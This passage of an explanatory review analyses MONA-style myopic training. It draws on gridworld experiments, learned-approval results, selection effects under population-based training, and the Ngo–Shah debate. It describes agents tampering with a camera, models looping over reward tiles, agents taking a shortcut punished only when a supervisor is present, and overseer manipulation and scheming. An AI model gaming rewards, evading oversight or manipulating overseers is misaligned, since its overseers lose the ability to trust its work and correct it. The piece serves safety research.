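To cover the range between MONA and ordinary RL, Farquhar and colleagues define M-step myopia. At step i, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σⱼ δ^(j−i) · rᴵ(sⱼ, aⱼ) + rᴬ(s_k, a_k) ]

The index j runs from i to k = i + M − 1, the last step within the horizon. The sum contains the next M immediate rewards, and the approval term adds the overseer's forecast of what follows them. With M = 1, this is MONA's objective. The paper's formula has one more reward in the sum and puts the approval two steps later, but its experiments also count a horizon of 1 as MONA.

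A discount factor can also shorten an agent's horizon, but only gradually. With δ at 0.9, a reward 13 steps away still counts for about a quarter of its value, so a large enough reward could influence the agent. M-step myopia counts rewards within M steps in full and excludes all later ones.

The grid is small enough that value iteration can find the best move in every position without a neural network. The program first calculates the most reward the agent can get in one move from each position, then uses those values to calculate the most the agent can get in two moves, and so on. Stopping after M rounds gives an agent with a horizon of M.

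To see what to expect without approval, suppose the agent starts in a position where it can push in one box in 4 moves. Tampering takes 14 moves and gets two boxes in, the first on move 8.

| Optimisation horizon | Score within the horizon, one box | Score within the horizon, tampering | Route favoured at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.03 | −0.03 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.96 | −0.04 | One box |
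| 13 | 0.96 | 0.87 | One box |
| 14 | 0.96 | 1.86 | Tampering |

With a horizon of 3, every route yields the same total reward, so the agent has no reason to approach the boxes. At horizons of 4 to 13, it favours the intended behaviour because the second box is still out of reach. At 14 or more, it favours tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same progression in their experiments. Without approval, agents with short horizons failed at the task, those with longer horizons did what the designers wanted, and those with the longest tampered with the camera. The change was gradual across the starting positions, presumably because the boxes are closer to the hole in some of them.

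With perfect approval, even a one-step horizon is enough. In the example, the right first move has a penalty of 0.01 and leads to a position from which the ideal policy would get 0.97, for a total of 0.96. A move in the wrong direction totals 0.94 because the agent would have to undo it. The one-step agent therefore makes the right move, even though it gets no credit for the box that falls three moves later.

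But a long horizon is still unsafe even with perfect approval. The approval term covers only what happens after the last step the agent counts. An agent with a horizon of 14 counts both points for the two boxes before the overseer's forecast begins, so tampering still scores higher.

### How accurate the approval has to be

As the noise in the approval increased, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well, because noise can reverse the order of moves whose scores are close. In the example, the right move and the wrong one differ by only 0.02. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each forecast, the right move gets the higher total about 92% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels Farquhar and colleagues tested, it does so only about 51% of the time.

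Even such noisy approval can help the agent avoid a serious mistake. If a push leaves both boxes stuck against walls where the agent cannot get behind them, the rest of the episode is worth about −0.5 instead of nearly 1. The noisy forecasts would rank that push below a move that avoids this about 87% of the time. But avoiding such mistakes does not help the agent find its way to the hole, so it needs a horizon long enough for the reward itself to partly guide it.

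Farquhar and colleagues report that even at high noise levels, the agent performed well without tampering at some horizon. To find that horizon, they had to compare the agents' behaviour with the behaviour they wanted. A designer who could not recognise the exploit would see only that reward kept rising as the horizon grew.

Very noisy approval led to more tampering than no approval. This may be because random errors make some positions look much better than they are, and an agent that plans several moves ahead will head for the most overrated position it can reach. If a box blocks the camera there, the agent has already completed part of the exploit. Without approval, the agent needs a longer horizon to solve the task, but approval errors don't steer it toward such positions.

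### Why a short horizon guarantees nothing

Farquhar and colleagues think it is roughly right that lengthening the horizon trades safety for performance, with each extra step adding some reward and some risk, but they show that this cannot be a general rule. In their counterexample, an agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, each with three rewards. It takes the upper path and earns 91 in total when it optimises one step ahead, but takes the lower path and earns −91 when it optimises two steps ahead.

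Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path would produce these totals:

| Optimisation horizon | Upper path, reward counted | Lower path, reward counted | Path chosen | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The one-step agent does well only because the path that starts better also happens to end better. The two-step agent avoids the loss of 10 because the gain of 100 that follows it is beyond its horizon. Only optimising over the full episode guarantees the highest total. Among shorter horizons, a longer one can reduce the total as well as increase it.

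An agent with a horizon of M can also, by luck, carry out an exploit longer than M steps if the preparation looks worthwhile for some other reason. In the made-up example, suppose the honest route starts by pushing a box into the bottom row, next to the hole. The box then blocks the camera, and 13 of the 14 tampering moves remain. An agent with a horizon of 13 makes this first move in order to push in one box, but it recalculates at every step, so it then switches to tampering.

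Even a one-step agent would finish an exploit that something else had nearly completed. Suppose one box has already fallen in unseen and the other is right next to the hole. Pushing the second box in earns 1 point immediately. If approval is a forecast of only what follows the move, as in MONA's theorems, it includes no penalty for the move itself, so the agent pushes the box in. The MONA agent avoids the exploit in this game because it has no reason to get into that position.

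Farquhar and colleagues argue that stumbling on an exploit is much less dangerous than optimising for one, because long exploits that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by accident. Their argument is less reassuring when honest work and the exploit begin with the same actions, as they can in Camera Dropbox.

When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the horizon can also indirectly affect a trained policy. With a horizon of five steps, the policy learns to choose the fifth action based on rewards up to the ninth step. Training the first action takes that fifth action into account, but gives no direct credit for rewards after the fifth step. Farquhar and colleagues say the consequences are hard to predict, but expect them to be milder than those of optimising over the whole episode.

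### When the exploit is longer or shorter than the task

The longest safe horizon depends on the length of the exploit. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the two boxes with four semi-transparent ones and varied how many it took to block the camera, from one to three. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer its horizon could be before it tampered. The overall pattern stayed the same when they instead enlarged the grid, which lengthened both the task and the exploit. They acknowledge that designers of a real system would not know the length of its shortest exploit and would have to guess cautiously.

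In Camera Dropbox, the exploit takes longer than the honest task, so some horizons are long enough for the task but too short for the exploit. Other gridworlds lack this difference. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of several such games. In one, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles on a racetrack and is supposed to complete laps. The models learned to step onto one arrow tile, step back and repeat. At the two larger sizes, they earned a reward of about 22, while their score for real progress, which can reach about 50, ended near 0.

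This exploit needs only a couple of moves, far fewer than a lap. A horizon long enough to include a lap would include the exploit many times over, so shortening the horizon cannot rule out the exploit without also ruling out the lap. An overseer who disapproved of stepping back could prevent the exploit, but that would be due to the approval rather than the myopic optimisation.

Çağatan and Zhao also tried an RL algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps more precisely by comparing different actions the model took from the same position. In a game with a shortcut that is punished only when a supervisor is present, the model still learned to take the shortcut. Each action still got credit for rewards later in the episode, so this did not test MONA. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the model settled on the shortcut before trying the safe route, so the algorithm had no better behaviour to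 reinforce.

### Removing an exploit the agent has already learned

Failure to explore could also explain why a MONA agent does not tamper. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues switched from value iteration to neural networks trained by PPO, with perfect approval. In ten runs for each method, ordinary RL learned to block the camera and MONA learned to push in one box. They then started MONA training from a policy that always tampered. The agent stopped tampering and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch.

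They ran this second experiment three times and plotted the best run, but report that all three were similar. The experiment is one of the clearer demonstrations of how MONA works, because the agent started out knowing the exploit and training still removed it. The agent also went on to do the task, so it didn't stop tampering because it had become incapable. But the agent was trained with perfect approval, which no real overseer could provide.

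### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

The independent researcher Nathan Heath tried to replace perfect approval with something closer to a real overseer. His preprint from March 2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, trains simple classifiers to judge each move and uses their output as the reward. He compares his best run with the results that the original team had released:

| Training | Tampering | Intended behaviour | Failure |
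|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | Not reported |

Heath read the figures in the first two rows from the released files and did not repeat the PPO training behind them, so they confirm what the original team measured but are not an independent replication. He did rerun the value-iteration version on his own computer.

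The learned approval combines two classifiers. One predicts the probability that an episode will end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it will end in tampering. The approval for a move is the first probability minus the second. For example, a move with a 30% chance of the intended behaviour and a 10% chance of tampering gets 0.2, and a move with chances of 25% and 40% gets −0.15. The original approval is added to the game's own reward, but the learned approval replaces that reward.

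The absence of tampering in the best run is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. If episodes with neither the intended behaviour nor tampering count as failures, the agent failed about 88% of the time. Its average score under the ideal reward was −0.363. If each failure used all 50 steps and scored −0.5, the successes averaged about 0.65, which means they took around 35 steps. On a grid this small, that looks more like wandering than a learned skill.

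The agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 full-length episodes. The longest run in the study lasted 3,072 steps, while the original PPO runs lasted about a million, enough for 20,000 such episodes. Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes a long series of correct moves, so an agent might never complete the exploit in 31 episodes, whatever its reward.

Comparisons at the same training length would show whether the learned approval or the short training caused the failure. If MONA with perfect approval also failed after 1,536 steps, the classifiers might be adequate. If ordinary RL didn't tamper after 1,536 steps either, the 0% tampering rate would not be evidence for learned approval. The main results table has neither comparison, nor an untrained agent's success rate. Heath also picked the best of many configurations and ran most of them with only one random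 seed, so the 11.9% may be partly luck.

Heath acknowledges most of these problems. He notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper, and that longer training might either improve performance or bring the tampering back. He also discloses that language model agents wrote some of the code and ran some of the experiments, and he has published the settings and outputs so that others can check them. He still concludes that the main challenge has shifted to building approval models that preserve performance, but his results can't support that yet because they don't show that the approval models caused the poor performance. No replication with longer training appears to have been published by early October 2026, although a million steps in such a small game should take little computing power.

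This kind of approval has a more basic problem that longer training would not fix. The classifier that predicts tampering needs training episodes labelled as tampering. In this game, a program can supply the labels because the rules are built into it, but MONA is meant for exploits that the overseer cannot recognise. Designers who could label exploits reliably could use ordinary RL and subtract a penalty at the end of each tampering episode. If they missed an exploit, the classifier would not learn to detect it and might even approve its first step.

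The perfect approval in the original experiments also contains inside knowledge, since it comes from a reward that penalises the second box. But that knowledge is about the goal of pushing in one box, and an overseer could plausibly have it without suspecting that an agent might block the camera. The runs without approval support this reading, because at some horizons those agents completed the task without tampering, although their reward did not penalise a second box. A closer test of MONA's purpose would train the approval model on forecasts from people who knew the goal but had never seen an agent block the camera.

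## Whether short-horizon training yields short-sighted behaviour

MONA's training gives an action no credit for later reward. The trained agent may still have long-range plans, and Farquhar and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They point out that language models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs, because they imitate people who plan. An agent trained one step at a time can likewise behave in ways that make sense only over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues add that if developers give a model a stable character, it may pursue exploits that RL never rewarded.

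Long-range behaviour could also return through a part of the training process that depends on later reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this possibility.

### A game in which planning ahead costs reward

Krueger and colleagues built what they call unit tests, tiny environments where a learner can raise its later score in a way the designers don't intend. In one, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the one before:

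| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner with an optimisation horizon of one step should still defect, whatever it did before. Cooperation is the undesired behaviour here because, like writing easy tests in the coding task, it is done for the sake of later reward. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

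The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. It almost always passed when trained with a simple policy-gradient algorithm and a one-step horizon.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After a fixed number of steps, the program ranks the learners by their latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts the learning rates. Each learner still trained with a one-step horizon, but the agents often failed when populations were large and the intervals between selections were short. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. The paper plots the cooperation rates but doesn't list them.

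A prediction task showed the same pattern. The model had to guess two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for each was 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Models trained in the ordinary way kept to the best guesses, while population-based training produced models that sacrificed immediate accuracy to improve later accuracy.

### Why selection restores foresight

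Each learner updates only on its current reward, but selection compares learners by their latest reward, which depends partly on their earlier actions. A habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −0.5, so selection copies the cooperator.

A large population makes it more likely that some learner starts out as a strong cooperator. Given how the experiment set the starting policies, the most cooperative of 10 learners would typically begin by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection give such learners more chances to spread.

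Even when selection took place after every step, it favoured cooperation, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, and is receiving the benefit. If one of five cooperators switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 at first, and selection copies it. From its next step it earns −0.5, less than the cooperators, so selection begins to remove it.

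Two further experiments separated these explanations. An outer algorithm that maximised the total reward over each interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning with a one-step horizon and no outer loop produced mostly cooperative agents in 10 of 30 runs. This algorithm kept an average reward for each action but ignored what the agent had done before. An agent that sticks to one action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. In the mostly cooperative runs, the two averages stayed close, at about −0.07.

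The Q-learning result needed a contrived start, with a fixed first state and one invented memory of defecting. Without these, the agents always learned to defect. The agents also couldn't see their previous action. If they could, they would have found that defecting earned 0.5 more whichever action they had taken before. A MONA agent normally sees its earlier steps, so this confusion is less of a worry than selection, which works whether or not the agent can see its history.

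### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through the copies of the game. If there are more learners than steps between selections, a learner never returns to a copy in time to benefit from what it did there. A cooperator still loses 0.5, but the extra 1 goes to the next learner to arrive, which competes with the cooperator for selection.

This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

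Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service. The recommender predicted which of 10 kinds of article a user would click, and its choices changed the users. Showing an article increased interest in that kind, and user types that liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training with 20 learners made predictions more accurate but also changed the users faster. Among learners with over 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy, while less accurate learners caused less change.

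Swapping barely affected this drift, and without population-based training, swapping mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuited to this environment because the user populations in different copies diverge, so what works in one copy may fail in another.

### What could act as an outer loop today

These experiments used very small models, so extending their results to language model training is an inference. The most obvious candidate for an outer loop is choosing which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to keep. Suppose one MONA checkpoint writes easy tests in 2% of episodes and another in 10%, and that easy tests raise the program's reward from 0.6 to 1.0. If the checkpoints are otherwise equal, the second averages 0.032 more reward per full episode. A team that picks checkpoints by full-episode reward would tend to keep the second, even though no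 training update rewarded easy tests for their effect on later reward.

Choosing once between training runs has limited power, because it can only pick behaviour that is already there. If one run in 100 learns an exploit by chance, the best of 10 runs will be one that learned it at most about a tenth of the time. Population-based training is stronger because it selects repeatedly and continues training from the winners. Tuning the learning rate, the KL penalty or the overseer's instructions by full-episode reward also selects repeatedly, but less directly, because it doesn't copy the model's parameters. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings with which both methods worked and did not tune them to a specific quantity, so this effect was probably small in their experiments. The optimisation horizon is also a setting, and tuning it for reward in Camera Dropbox would have led to tampering.

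Training the overseer on outcomes would bring back long-term incentives more directly. A commenter on the MONA blog post proposed letting a weaker, trusted model make the decisions and training a stronger model only to give advice that the weaker one likes. Farquhar and colleagues replied that if the weaker model is itself trained to solve the task, it will learn to accept all the advice and no longer constrain the stronger one. Fine-tuning a MONA agent on complete episodes that ended well would have a similar effect, since it would reinforce early steps for leading to later success.

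Designers could avoid these problems by selecting checkpoints with a measure that the policy cannot influence, if they have one. They could also adapt context swapping by having one checkpoint write the tests and another write the program. A checkpoint that wrote easy tests would then raise a competitor's score instead of its own. Programming problems don't change in response to the agent, so the difficulty with the news service might not arise.

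### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training has no clear safety benefit even without an outer loop. His starting point is that any approval can be rewritten as an ordinary reward. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, let s′ be the next situation, and let δ be the discount factor. Ordinary RL then favours exactly the same actions if the reward is

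R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − δ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose that δ is 1 and that an overseer's approval is 0.9 for varied tests, 0.6 for easy ones, and 0.8 for the best program after either. The formula gives the tests rewards of 0.1 and −0.2. The program, as the last step, keeps its 0.8. The totals are 0.9 and 0.6, the same as the original approval.

Ngo concludes that the same kind of thinking succeeds under myopic and non-myopic training. If approval reflects long-term value, an agent benefits from working out the long-term consequences of its actions, even though myopic training never credits it with those consequences. So myopic training gives no particular reason to expect a short-sighted agent.

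He grants that the methods differ if the agent can tamper with its reward, but doubts that it would discover tampering by accident. An agent that found a way to rewrite its training code would probably have been looking for one, so it would already have intended to tamper. This argument is weaker for simpler exploits. In the coding task, agents trained by both methods stumbled on easy tests, but only ordinary RL reinforced them.

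Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to dismiss. In his example, a book turns out to be propaganda for AI, and the overseer has to predict the later paragraphs to judge the first. If the prediction is detailed enough, it contains the propaganda and can influence the overseer as the finished book would. If it is too vague for that, it may also be too vague to train a capable agent. For instance, an overseer who wants a rocket has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need. Manipulation might require more precise predictions than useful work does, but Ngo thinks engineering usually leaves less room for error.

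### The replies

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. He defended it by arguing that small mistakes in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small mistakes in approval probably won't. He cited a boat-racing agent that went round in circles to collect points, which a person judging each move would not have approved of. Ngo countered that an overseer who could notice bad behaviour could also penalise it under ordinary RL.

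Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole episode before approving its individual steps. Ngo objected that if a series of actions misled the overseer about the final result, every action in it would earn approval. The loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker later supported his objection, and MONA does not allow approval to be based on what actually happened. Farquhar and colleagues make a small exception for computer-using agents, letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action to prevent silly mistakes.

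Another commenter thought that training would produce a dangerous policy only if many separate judgements happened to align. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, because the overseer bases them all on the same expected outcome. Evan Hubinger pointed to training that rewards an agent only for matching what the overseer would do. Under this training, the overseer never evaluates the consequences of the agent's actions, so there is no forecast to manipulate. Ngo accepted this but doubted that such agents would be as capable as those trained in other ways.

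Shah thought the main disagreement was over whether an overseer can base approval on anything other than an estimate of how good an action's consequences are, and Ngo broadly agreed with that description. Shah expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for example because AI systems help with the judging, and therefore able to give other kinds of feedback too. He conceded that an overseer training a more capable agent would probably have to focus on consequences, and that myopic training might then be little or no better than ordinary RL at making the agent generalise in the right way. This concession matters for MONA because its designers want to use it on superhuman systems.

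In his interview with Filan (2025), Lindner accepts that a policy that manipulates the overseer could be optimal under MONA's objective. But he thinks training is unlikely to produce one, because Ngo's argument starts with a model that already plans to manipulate. A model without such plans would change in small steps, and each step would have to receive more approval than the alternatives.

In Filan's counterexample, an AI system makes chemicals for a person to assess, and one of them happens to make people slightly woozy and pleased. The person foresees giving it a good rating later, so they approve it now. A slightly stronger version gets slightly more approval, and so on. Lindner did not object to the story itself, but said that the later reward had leaked into the approval.

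Filan thinks the danger is greatest when the overseer can foresee that a plan will succeed but not that it will use bad means. An overseer who can't foresee the success has no reason to approve the plan, and one who also foresees the bad means will reject it. This could happen when an agent sets up a company to pursue a goal, because the overseer may trust the company to reach the goal without being able to predict its methods. Lindner expects such cases to be uncommon, but says the team has no general way to design approval that avoids them.

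None of these replies rules out an agent that acquires long-range goals of its own. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even if the training episodes are short. MONA's approval rewards actions for their long-term usefulness, so the argument plausibly applies to it. The argument is conceptual, though. A direct test would apply MONA to a language model that already pursues an exploit over many steps and check whether the exploit disappears. The Camera Dropbox run that began with a tampering policy did this with a small network, which had no pretraining that could have given it goals of its own.
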